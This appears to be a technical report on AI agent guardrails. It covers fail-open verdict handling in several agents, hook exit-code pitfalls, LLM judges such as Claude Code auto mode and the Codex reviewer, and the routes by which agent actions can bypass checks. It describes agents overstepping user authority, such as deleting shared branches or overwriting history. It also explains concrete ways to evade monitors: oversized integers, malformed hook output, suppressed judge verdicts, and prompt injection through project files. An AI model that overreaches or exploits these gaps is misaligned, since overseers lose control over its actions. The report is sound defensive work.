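Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how 40 popular open-source agents handle language model replies in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*. They found 496 call sites, places where a program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply. At most of these sites, the model chooses a tool, writes code or summarises text. At 50 of them, in 17 agents, the model classifies or scores something and the program branches on the answer, which is also how a guardrail uses a model.

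The researchers wanted to know whether the code around each call guarantees what the rest of the program relies on. They call these guarantees a contract, which can include conditions to check before the call, instructions in the prompt, and conditions the reply must meet. If the shop used a model to judge refunds, the contract might require the program to have the price before it calls the model, and to accept only "allow", "deny" or "ask a person" as a reply.

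A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so Weng and colleagues split the search for missing checks between language-model agents that were given different information. One agent read the code and described what each call was for, leaving out the existing checks and fallbacks. Another saw only that description and derived the contract the call ought to have. A third read the code without seeing that contract and listed what the program enforced. A fourth compared the contract with the list. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments on the agents' work and agreed closely with one another.

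At 82% of the sites, the program had checks in code both before and after the model call. Only 26 of the 492 sites with a judged contract (5.3%) met the full contract. The rate was only slightly higher, at 5.8%, for sites where the model's reply could steer the program, although 91% of those sites had checks both before and after the call.

The 5.3% is a harsh measure because a site fails if even one constraint is only partly met. If each site had four constraints, each met independently with a probability of 90%, only 66% of sites would pass. A fairer measure is the share of expected constraints that were unmet, which was 63% of 2,699. In most of those cases, the program checked the property only for some values or on some paths. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might have written somewhat different contracts.

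One recurring fault was fail-open handling, in which a program that should reject an invalid reply instead substitutes a default or passes the failure on as a normal result. The study found 146 such gaps at 128 sites in 30 of the 40 agents. Fail-open handling accounted for 57 of the 130 constraints marked "conflicting", the worst result, which means that the code permits exactly what the constraint forbids.

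Not all 146 gaps in the study are guardrails that fail open, because the category also includes defaults that skip an action. For example, the agent JARVIS skips the tool call if the model's reply contains no "yes". That default may spoil a task, but it doesn't execute anything.

The study also suggests where such defaults come from. Weng and colleagues counted 479 instances of error handling and retrying among the mechanisms that act on a reply, but only 114 checks that a value belongs to a permitted set or range. Developers had put more work into keeping the agent running than into limiting what it would accept. Continuing with blank text is usually better than crashing when the missing text is a summary, but it does real damage when the missing text is a security verdict.

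### Gemini CLI and STORM

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a policy enforcer that users can switch on. Before a tool call runs, the enforcer sends the proposed call and that tool's security policy to a model, which must return a verdict of allow, deny or ask the user.

If the tool has no policy, the enforcer has the model check the call against an empty one, so the model returns a verdict without any rules to apply. The enforcer returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty or does not parse, or if the request to the model fails. Five of the function's six return paths allow the call, and only a reply that parses can lead to a denial.

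Further along, Gemini CLI has two guards that fail closed when a checker throws an error. They don't catch a failed request because the enforcer has already converted the error into an ordinary "allow", identical to the answer of a model that read the policy and approved the call. Testing the two outer guards alone would correctly show that they fail closed. The enforcer needs less error handling, because if it had passed the error on, the guards would have stopped the call.

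The other case comes from STORM, a system that researches a topic and writes an article about it. STORM first asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requests either "Yes." or "No." with the number of a reason, and the code rejects the topic if the reply begins with "No". Every other reply counts as approval, including a "no" in lower case and a refusal to answer. A model is especially likely to refuse when the topic should be rejected.

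STORM does reject the topic if the call to the model throws an exception. The same function fails closed on an error and open on an unexpected reply. Testing for "Yes" instead of "No" would make it fail closed on both.

### How many of these gaps matter

Weng and colleagues then tested which gaps could do harm. They counted a gap as exploitable if a real entry point led to it, an attacker or a mistaken model could supply a bad value, and some part of the program would act on that value without a further check. Of the 146 fail-open gaps, 23 met all three conditions.

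The researchers then traced the attack again for each exploitable gap, as if the developers had closed it. Closing the fail-open gap alone broke none of the 23 attack chains and narrowed one. For comparison, in 26 exploitable gaps, a program ran an action without checking that it was among those on offer. Closing these broke 19 chains and narrowed four.

The difference arises because many exploitable gaps are missing checks that play no role in the attack, such as a rule that the reply must not be empty. Rejecting malformed replies does not help if an attacker can get a harmful value accepted in a well-formed one. A developer with a week to work on a typical agent should probably validate actions before repairing defaults.

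The result is weaker evidence about guardrails, for two reasons. First, the screening excluded any gap that a user can reach only by changing the default configuration. That rule would exclude the Gemini CLI enforcer because users must switch it on, even though those who do are relying on it. Second, most call sites produce something other than a verdict. When the reply is itself the permission to act, an attacker only needs it to default to "allow". Failing closed is not sufficient either, because the harness must also obey the verdict. In the browser agent skyvern, the code that carries out clicks never reads the policy engine's denial.

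### Exit codes in Claude Code

Claude Code lets users attach a hook that runs before each tool call and can block it. The usual kind is a command hook, a script that reports its result through an exit code, the number every program returns when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure. Claude Code interprets the codes differently, according to Anthropic's reference documentation for hooks. Code 2 blocks the call. Code 0 means the hook ran properly, and the hook can print a decision as JSON. Any other code is, by default, a "non-blocking error", and the call goes ahead.

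A script that crashes often exits with 1, and so do many scripts whose authors meant to signal a refusal. The documentation warns that a hook which enforces a policy should use 2. Since version 2.1.295, users can also set a hook's `onFailure` field to "block", which changes the result for most failures:

| What the command hook does | By default | With `onFailure` set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with 2 | Blocks the call | Blocks the call |
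| Exits with 0 and prints a valid denial | Blocks the call | Blocks the call |
| Exits with 0 and prints nothing, or plain text | Call continues | Call continues |
| Exits with another code and prints no valid JSON | Call continues | Blocks the call |
| Cannot start | Call continues | Blocks the call |
| Reaches its time limit | Call continues | Blocks the call |
| Exits with 0 and prints broken JSON | Call continues | Blocks the call |

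A hook that returns no decision does not approve the call. Claude Code still applies its normal permission rules and may ask the user, so the effect of a failed hook depends on which other checks remain. A user who approves each command by hand can still reject the call, but if the user has told the agent to proceed without asking, the hook may have been the only check.

Under the third row of the table, a call can go through even though a hook denied it. Claude Code reads a hook's output as JSON only if the output contains nothing but JSON. If the user's shell prints a greeting whenever it starts, the greeting and the denial together count as plain text. The rules don't count plain text as a failure, so the call continues even with the "block" setting. A hook can avoid this by exiting with code 2, which blocks the call whatever the hook prints.

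The defaults also vary with the type of hook and the machine. Hooks that applications register as functions through the Claude Agent SDK block the call when they time out. The "block" setting works for command hooks and for hooks that query a web address, but not for command hooks that run in the background. On a Windows machine without Git Bash, a version of the bash shell, a failed command hook can block the call even if nobody has set `onFailure`. The same hook fails open once someone installs Git Bash, so a team could see a guardrail fail closed in testing and later lose that protection by installing a developer tool.

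When several hooks check the same call, the most restrictive answer applies, according to Anthropic's introductory guide. A denial overrides a request to ask the user, which overrides an approval. A hook that fails in the default way gives no answer, so the other hooks determine the outcome. If the only other hook writes each command to a log, the log will look normal even though the guardrail is doing nothing.

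*Claude Code Hook Exit 127?* describes a prolonged failure of this kind, reported in issue 81458 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. The article is by Mercer, a pen name of the developer-tools team at Aident, which sells tool connections for agents. In the reported session, the path to the project contained a space, and the hook settings did not put the path in quotation marks. The shell split the path at the space, looked for a program that did not exist, and exited with 127, the usual code for a command it cannot find. Eleven hooks missed 6,865 invocations in that session, and the tool calls went ahead.

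Several hooks can run for one call, so the number of unchecked calls may have been much smaller than 6,865. More troubling, the usual inspections would have found nothing wrong. Mercer notes that in such cases the hook still appears in Claude Code's list of hooks, and the script works when someone runs it by hand. The article recommends a small wrapper script that exits with 2 if the real check is missing. The wrapper helps with missing dependencies, but only the "block" setting covers cases where the wrapper itself fails to start. To test the setting, Anthropic's documentation suggests leaving the script missing, asking for a harmless command and seeing whether Claude Code blocks it.

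An exit code is also an unreliable verdict when the shell uses the same code for its own errors, because a broken check can then look like a denial. In August 2026, lezli01 reported in *cursor cli windows hook bug* that Cursor was refusing every tool call on a Windows machine. Cursor had written the hook command in PowerShell syntax but ran it in bash, which failed to parse it and exited with 2, and Cursor treated that code as a denial. The failure was safe, but the user could not tell a broken check from a strict one, and lezli01 asked Cursor to treat them differently.

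### An integer that bypassed the decision point

In the examples so far, the verdict was missing because of an accident. Oathpost, however, had a defect that an agent could trigger through the argument of a tool call.

Oathpost can intercept calls in four places: inside the agent's code, in a gateway in front of tool servers, in a network proxy, and in a hook for coding agents. All four are supposed to send each call to the same decision point. In Shaw's example, a policy limited a search tool to 100 results, and an agent requested 10^30. The first three sent the request to the decision point, which refused it and recorded the refusal, but the hook did not send it.

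Before the hook sends a call, it checks the size of the arguments against Oathpost's 4 MiB limit. To measure them, it writes them out with a JSON library that accepts only integers between −(2^53 − 1) and 2^53 − 1, a range in which 64-bit floating-point numbers represent every integer exactly. At 2^53, the library raised an error. The hook treated every error at this point as a sign that the arguments were too large, so it stopped. The decision point accepts these numbers and evaluates them normally, but the hook was written on the assumption that it would refuse such input.

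Shaw confirmed this by connecting the hook to a stand-in decision point set to deny every call. With an argument of 2^53 − 1, the hook sent one query and passed on the denial, but with 2^53 it sent no query.

If the session was set to fail closed, the hook blocked the call but gave the wrong reason and recorded no decision. It would also have blocked harmless calls containing a large number, such as a long identifier. If the session was set to fail open, the hook returned no verdict, and a counter of "evidence gaps" increased by one. The call then passed to the coding agent's own permission rules, as it does in Claude Code when a hook returns no decision.

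Oathpost fails open by default. Its operators can run a policy in "observe" mode, which only records decisions, or in "enforce" mode, which acts on them. Even in enforce mode, a broken check stops the call only if a separate setting is on, though an operator might reasonably expect enforce mode to be enough. The hook also displayed a message incorrectly saying that observe mode had let the call run, even when the session was in enforce mode.

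The hand-written test cases contained no integer that large. Shaw found the defect by generating 1,360 further cases with unusual values, five of which triggered it.

### Who controls the failure rate

Failing open can look like a small risk if the check rarely fails. A short calculation shows when that is wrong. Let *u* be the probability that a harmful call produces no verdict, and let *r* be the fraction of harmful calls that the check stops when it does reach a verdict. The probability that a harmful call runs is

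- *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*) if the guardrail fails open, and
- (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*) if it fails closed.

The term (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*) covers calls that the check judges and wrongly allows. Failing open adds all the calls that it never judges, so the difference between the two policies is exactly *u*. For a check that stops 95% of the harmful calls it judges, the results are:

| Harmful calls without a verdict (*u*) | Harm when failing open | Harm when failing closed |
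|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 4.95% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 62% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

These figures are illustrative, not measured. At *u* = 0.6, failing open lets through 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 62% of harmful calls, and failing closed lets through 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%. A better check hardly helps a guardrail that fails open. If the check stopped 99% of the harmful calls it judged instead of 95%, the 62% would fall only to 60.4%.

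*u* concerns harmful calls, and the logs mostly describe honest work, so an operator who finds that one logged check in a thousand fails can't conclude that *u* is 0.001. An attacker who can influence the agent's requests through prompt injection does not pick them at random. In Oathpost, five of 1,360 deliberately strange generated cases (0.4%) produced no verdict. Ordinary traffic might never contain the large integer that triggers the defect, but for an attacker who knows about the defect and can get such an integer into the arguments, *u* is 1.

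The malformed replies in Cursor had a similar weakness. According to *beforeShellExecution hook*, quotation marks in a command could produce a reply that Cursor could not parse, so the command being checked affected whether the check returned a usable verdict. If a check's running time or output format depends on the call, the agent has some influence over *u*, and therefore so does whoever is steering the agent.

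Attackers can't control other causes, such as the space in the project path that disabled the hooks for honest and hostile calls alike. Even for these causes, an average failure rate can mislead. A policy server that is down for nine hours a year fails about 0.1% of the time, but *u* is 1 during those nine hours. An agent that keeps retrying a refused call may still be retrying when the outage begins.

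When a guardrail fails closed, an attacker who breaks the check also blocks their own call, so in the last column of the table, harm falls as failures rise. Forced failures can still interrupt legitimate work, which is the main reason some builders prefer to fail open. The formula covers only a single attempt. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once, so a guardrail that fails closed should also limit how often the agent may retry.

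### A test with the default flipped

One experiment appears to show that the default hardly matters. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tool-Guard, a defence against attackers who hide instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools. Before each tool call, a language model judges whether the tool fits the user's task and whether the arguments look suspicious. By default, the model is to treat the tool as fitting and the arguments as harmless. The share of successful attacks stayed near zero when the researchers reversed both defaults and reran the test with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work.

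The defaults in this test are sentences in the judge's prompt that specify which verdict to favor in doubtful cases. A model that follows them still returns a verdict. Reversing them does not change how the surrounding code handles an empty reply or invalid JSON. The experiment was about how strict the judge should be in such cases, and it provides little evidence about failing open or closed.

Reversing the error handler would probably have changed the benchmark results very little. The benchmark's attacks are designed to make the agent take a harmful step, not to prevent the judge from returning a verdict. Shi and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to Tool-Guard, including some that a program refined over many attempts, but these were designed to make the judge approve a bad call. If nearly every call gets a verdict, *u* is close to zero, and the two formulas give almost the same result.

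The numbers are also small. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded in about 10% of the 97 tasks, so Tool-Guard had around ten successful attacks to prevent. One task changes the success rate by about one percentage point. Shi and colleagues report slight changes even in the runs without Tool-Guard, where no judge took part, so differences of that size are noise between runs.

A fixed benchmark measures only how often a check happens to fail on the attacks in the benchmark, so it cannot show how often the check would fail against someone trying to make it fail. To compare the two policies, a tester would have to suppress the verdict in a known share of the attacks, by cutting off the judge's reply or delaying it past the time limit, and then count how many harmful calls run.

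## Using a language model as the check

Some guardrails use a second language model to decide whether to allow an action. The harness sends it the proposed action with some context, and the model replies with a verdict. The model is slower than a list of rules, and nobody can fully predict its mistakes, but it can take into account what the user asked for.

### What rules cannot express

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents based on the company's internal log. One user told the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent selected branches on the shared server by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only branches on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

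Both commands would have been fine if the user had asked for them. A rule against deleting shared branches would block users who want them deleted, and a rule permitting it would also let the agent delete them on a guess. Whether the deletion is authorized depends on what the user said earlier in the conversation. In the shop, a customer might ask for a refund on a broken camera, and the agent might also refund the camera bag from the same order. Both refunds are below the limit and match the price paid, but the customer never mentioned the bag.

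Rules catch simple mistakes with little computation. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested rule-based guards that look for faults such as missing arguments and tell the agent what to correct. Their false-positive rate was 0.5%, but they recovered only 19.9% of the agents' failures. Many of those failures were skipped steps, which are not harmful in themselves.

### What the judge reads and how it answers

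The judge's prompt usually contains the policy, part of the conversation and the proposed action. With too little context, the judge can't determine what the user authorised. But any document in the prompt may contain text written by an attacker.

The model must give its verdict in a format that code can read. Claude Code's judge starts with a single token, yes or no. The reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, returns a risk score, a risk level and a rationale, according to the blog post *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026). *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) compared eleven guards and had the general-purpose models fill in a JSON object stating whether the user's request is malicious, whether a third party is attacking, and how harmful the action is. Ordinary code then combines these fields into a score and blocks the action if the score is 0.5 or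 higher.

Many model servers can enforce a format while the model is writing, a technique called constrained decoding. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The server sets the probability to zero for tokens that would break the format and picks from the rest, so a finished reply always parses. The model writes the fields in order, so a rationale can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

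Constrained decoding doesn't guarantee a verdict, because the reply can hit a length limit halfway through or the server can fail before it sends anything. The output format should also include "ask a person", since offering only "allow" and "deny" forces a choice even when the model has no basis for one.

### No verdict, a wrong verdict and a steered verdict

A model judge can fail by returning no usable verdict, by misjudging the action, or by following instructions hidden in the material it judges. Failing closed protects against only the first of these failures. In the other two cases, the enforcement point receives a well-formed "allow" that it can't distinguish from a correct one.

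Unlike ordinary code, a model judge can fail to return a verdict because of the content of the action it is checking. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *permission modes*, mentions a separate safety check that sometimes blocks the judge's own request. In the *ToolRosetta* tests, Claude Sonnet 5 returned an empty reply for the same two steps in every condition, even after retries. Both steps came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests. An attacker who knows of such material can therefore use it to prevent a verdict.

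An attacker can steer the judge's verdict through prompt injection. If the notes on the shop's order include a false claim that a manager has already approved the refund, a judge that reads them may accept the claim. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers at OpenAI found cases in which the Codex reviewer could be misled into approving commands without the user's approval. An average miss rate is a poor measure of this kind of failure, since an attacker can reuse whatever text works.

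### Auto mode in Claude Code

In auto mode, a model reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. By November 2026, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan started in this mode by default.

Only some actions reach the judge. Claude Code first applies the user's fixed rules, which can allow an action, deny it or require that the user be asked. It ignores allow rules so broad that they would permit arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing every Python command. It then approves most read-only actions and most file edits inside the working directory. Nearly everything else goes to the judge, including most shell commands and network requests.

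The judge works in two stages. The first answers with one token and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage rereads the input and reasons before it decides. Most actions never need the second stage. When one does, the server can reuse most of the first stage's computation because only the last instruction differs between the prompts.

Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages and all tool results from the judge. Without the messages, the agent cannot argue that a deletion is safe because the user "implicitly approved it". Withholding tool results keeps out the web pages and files in which attackers usually place instructions. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a strange address, the judge sees only the agent's attempt to send them, which is normally enough to catch the attack. However, the judge also can't tell whether the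 agent looked up a job number or invented it.

Anthropic also tried giving the judge other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the judge worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the judge then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Some outside text still reaches the judge. The agent writes the text of the tool call, and the judge also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that often comes with a project. A stranger who writes a project's CLAUDE.md can therefore address the judge directly.

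When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Error reference* and the page on permission modes describe what happens without a verdict:

| What goes wrong | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The judge's model is overloaded | Does not approve the action; the agent can retry |
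| The judge's reply does not parse | Blocks the action |
| The conversation is too long for the judge | Asks the user, or aborts the run if nobody is there to ask |
| A server-side review times out or returns unreadable results | Denies the action |

These responses all fail closed. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews the actions, and Claude Code distinguishes a server that failed to judge an action from one that does not review the session at all. If the server does not review the session, Claude Code sends the action to its own judge.

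### How often auto mode is wrong

A judge's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it allows, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. In figures from March 2026, Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for the two stages together, measured on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff. The miss rate was 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

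Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

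Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in coding sessions, while paid testers, many of whom probably approved prompts out of habit, caught 13.6%. The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the judge with synthetic cases. Anthropic then gave the judge more information about the project and its data rules, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks in that test, so the improvement did not come only from memorising known cases.

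In a third test, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time with auto mode off, so almost all of the protection came from the agent models themselves, and the test shows little about the judge. The Codex results are better evidence of what a judge can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

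*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, found far more misses when it tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the scope of the user's permission unclear. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority (81%), partly because many file edits never reached the judge. For the kinds of actions that auto mode does send to the judge, the miss rate was still 70.3%, and the false-alarm rate was 31.9%.

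These figures are consistent with the 17%, because the test used hard cases and Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. But they show that a miss rate measured on one set of actions can't be assumed to hold for another. A team whose users give vague instructions should expect worse results than Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses they can reach. When the agent needs to go outside the sandbox, a reviewer model can approve or deny the action in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

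The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run foreign code or send data out. The rate for prompt injections falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses too minor to block.

OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes a Codex reviewer that takes different input from Anthropic's judge. It reads relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, but hostile text in a tool output can reach it. Anthropic's judge is shielded from such text but can't trace the job number. No published test compares the two inputs with the same model and the same attacks, so it is unclear which choice is safer overall.

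The reviewer denies an action if the review times out, according to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove danger.

### The same action written as a shell command

Makers of guards usually test them on tool calls that give a function name and arguments in JSON. Coding agents often write the same action as a line of Python or a shell command. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested whether this difference in form changes a guard's verdict.

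The researchers took 1,938 steps from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentHarm, and used a program to rewrite each action as Python and as a shell command. A parser then converted each version back to confirm that the function and arguments had not changed. The user's request, the history and the correct verdict also stayed the same. As a control, they added a space to the end of the original action and counted how many verdicts changed.

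Five of the guards were small models that their makers had trained for this job. On AgentDojo, the shell form raised the false-alarm rates of four of them by 21 to 47 percentage points:

| Guard | False alarms, JSON form | Change in false alarms, shell form | Change in harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points | +34.9 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 points | 0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 points | +6.2 points |
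| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 points | +6.6 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The shell form did not help attackers here, since none of these guards caught fewer harmful actions, but it did lead to more blocking of legitimate work. Safiron, for instance, blocked more harmful and harmless actions alike. A team that chose TS-Guard for its 8% false-positive rate would find it blocking 29% of harmless shell commands, and would probably switch it off.

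Error rates for the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, moved by no more than 3.4 points under either rewriting on either benchmark. StepGuard was also stable, so specialised training does not necessarily make a guard fragile. AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron did poorly even before the rewriting, but they were built to judge whole plans or sequences of actions. That leaves two specialised guards designed for single steps, one stable and one not, which is too few to identify what causes the fragility.

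The researchers also removed the agent's explanation of each step. AgentDoG's false alarm rate on AgentDojo then rose by 11.9 points, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 3.2 points. Both models had evidently been judging the explanation as well as the action, which supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's messages.

Forty lines of code can convert the command back into a standard tool call, which removes the whole effect because the guard then receives its usual input. This works only for commands as regular as those in the test. The code cannot translate an arbitrary script, for the same reasons that shell commands are hard to check.

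### Ten harmful calls in 10,000

As in the Tether example, harmful calls are so rare that the check stops more harmless calls than harmful ones. If *N* calls include *H* harmful ones, a check with miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f* misses *m* × *H* harmful calls and stops *f* × (*N* − *H*) harmless ones.

For 10,000 calls with 10 harmful ones, auto mode's published rates give 0.17 × 10 = 1.7 missed calls and 0.004 × 9,990 ≈ 40 harmless calls stopped. The same calculation for other published rates gives:

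| Check | Harmful calls missed | Harmless calls stopped | Share of stopped calls that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage only | 0.7 | 849 | 1.1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| TS-Guard, JSON form | 1.2 | 779 | 1.1% |
| TS-Guard, shell form | 0.5 | 2,897 | 0.3% |

The rates for auto mode and TS-Guard come from different test sets, so the table does not show which is the better judge. The extra reasoning in auto mode's second stage lets through about 809 more harmless calls and about one more harmful call.

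Even with both stages, only about one in six stopped calls is harmful. A person who had to investigate each one would soon expect every alarm to be false. Auto mode avoids most of this work by sending the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another route. But the agent can also retry a harmful action in another form. At a 17% miss rate, three independent attempts would have a 43% chance of at least one success. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge that catches a harmful action once will often catch it again.

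### Can a model be part of a reference monitor?

A model judge can easily meet one of Anderson's requirements, since the code around it can make sure that every action goes through it. Making the judge tamperproof is harder, because the agent writes part of the judge's input even if it has no access to the judge's weights.

The requirement that a language model cannot meet today is being small enough to analyze completely. No known method can establish how a model with billions of parameters will respond to every possible input, and testing one input reveals little about similar ones. In the *ToolRosetta* control, the added space changed 3.4% of TS-Guard's verdicts on AgentDojo and 1.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Some of the changes in hosted models are ordinary randomness between runs, but a check whose verdict varies on the same input is no easier to verify.

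Statistical testing of a model judge cannot replace complete analysis, because it bounds the error rate only for future attacks drawn from the same source as the tests, and a real attacker looks for whatever the tests left out. Anderson's objection to relying on failed break-ins applies here too. Even for attacks from the same source, the bound depends on how many trials are independent. If a judge makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For the 720 failed attacks on Claude Code, that would be 0.4%. But those were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, and if the repeats add little information, the bound is nearer 3/72, or 4%.

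The judge also keeps changing. Auto mode used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 and Claude Sonnet 5 by September. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* (September version) notes that a model configured on Anthropic's server can override the default. It also lists new blocking rules in at least seven releases. Each change may be an improvement, but earlier test results describe a previous version of the judge.

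Sistla and colleagues conclude that model judges cannot give formal security guarantees, because their answers are probabilistic and prompt injection can influence them. The companies that build these judges largely agree. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. Anthropic warns that its judge can lose a boundary the user stated in conversation if Claude Code shortens the conversation and drops that message. Users who need a firm guarantee should add a deny rule instead.

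A model judge is easier to justify as a second layer on top of a deterministic check. If an action runs only when both the rules and the judge allow it, even a completely compromised judge cannot approve what the rules forbid. The judge therefore stays outside the trusted computing base for everything the rules guarantee. It can still block harmful actions that satisfy every rule, including some of the attacks that Sistla and colleagues think no formal monitor can catch.

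Auto mode has this structure for part of its work. Deny rules and explicit ask rules apply before the judge, so it cannot overrule them. Where no rule applies, the judge's "allow" is enough to run the action, so the judge is part of the trusted computing base. This remains true even with Anthropic's "hard denies", a category of actions, including data leaks, that the judge should never approve even at the user's request. Hard denies remove the question of whether the user consented, which caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined, but a model still has to recognise that an action is a leak.

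In Codex, the sandbox is the deterministic layer, but the reviewer can let an action run outside it, so the sandbox's limits hold only for actions the reviewer has not approved. OpenAI's *running codex safely* explains that, for its own staff, the company adds a network policy that blocks unwanted destinations and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones.

The shop could divide the work in the same way. Code would enforce the 200-dollar limit and compare each refund with the price paid, and a model would judge whether the customer's message supports the refund. A customer who fools the model could then get at most 200 dollars per refund without a staff member's approval, so the code should also limit the number of refunds.

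## Covering every route from the model to an effect

The 200-dollar limit in the shop's refund tool protects the shop only if that tool is the agent's only way to pay someone. Suppose the agent also has a shell, and the key for the payment service is in a settings file on the same machine. The agent could run a script that reads the key and sends money through the payment service directly. Neither the code that enforces the limit nor the model that judges requests would receive that payment request. Failing closed doesn't help here because it only blocks actions when a check fails, and both checks are working properly.

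A route is any way by which a model's output can lead to an effect. Anderson's requirement that a check is always invoked applies to all of them at once, and a builder can work towards it in five steps:

1. List the effects that matter. For the shop, the main one is money leaving the account.
2. List the routes to each effect. The shop has the refund tool, a script that contacts the payment service, a second agent that the first can instruct, and a program that pays out a spreadsheet of refunds every night.
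3. Put the check where as many routes as possible meet. All four end at the payment service, so the shop could put a small gate in front of it and give the payment key only to the gate.
4. Block the routes that avoid the check, for instance by refusing connections from the agent's machine to the payment service.
5. Try each blocked route and confirm that it fails.

Starting from the effects helps, because a list of tools omits routes that nobody thinks of as tools. Agents can also reach the same effect through a tool with weaker checks, as with the file edits that never reached auto mode's judge in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. *Metis* (Yu, 2026), which describes a runtime for software agents, argues that a gate must therefore report which routes to an effect it covers.

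### Fifteen routes

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 routes by which an agent's actions take effect. The researchers worked from the behavior of real harnesses and compared their list with lists from two AI models until all of them agreed. In plain words, the routes are:

- **Inside the harness's own process (2).** A tool can change something in memory only, or the harness can itself open a file or a network connection.
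- **Programs that the harness starts (2).** The program can finish during the tool call or keep running afterwards.
- **Network connections (2).** The agent's code can contact an outside address, or a helper program on the same machine that acts on the request or passes it on.
- **Calls to tool servers (4).** A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to agents, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The call can travel over the web protocol HTTP, through pipes to a child process, through another local channel, or from inside another tool.
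- **Other agents (1).** The agent can delegate the action.
- **Postponed work (1).** The agent can hand a task to a scheduler or background service.
- **Exchanges that are not tool calls (3).** The harness can act directly on the model's text, request something other than a tool from a tool server, or answer a request that the tool server starts.

Agreement among researchers and models doesn't prove that the list is complete, but the list is a much better starting point than the names of the agent's tools.

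### Eight places for the check

For each route, Toyoda and colleagues worked out what would happen with the check in each of eight places. "Checked" means the control evaluates the action. "Prevented" means something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks the action. "Bypassed" means neither happens. Some results depend on how a team connects the parts.

| Where the check is | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the set-up | Bypassed |
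|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same again, with local tool servers behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission checks plus an HTTP gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
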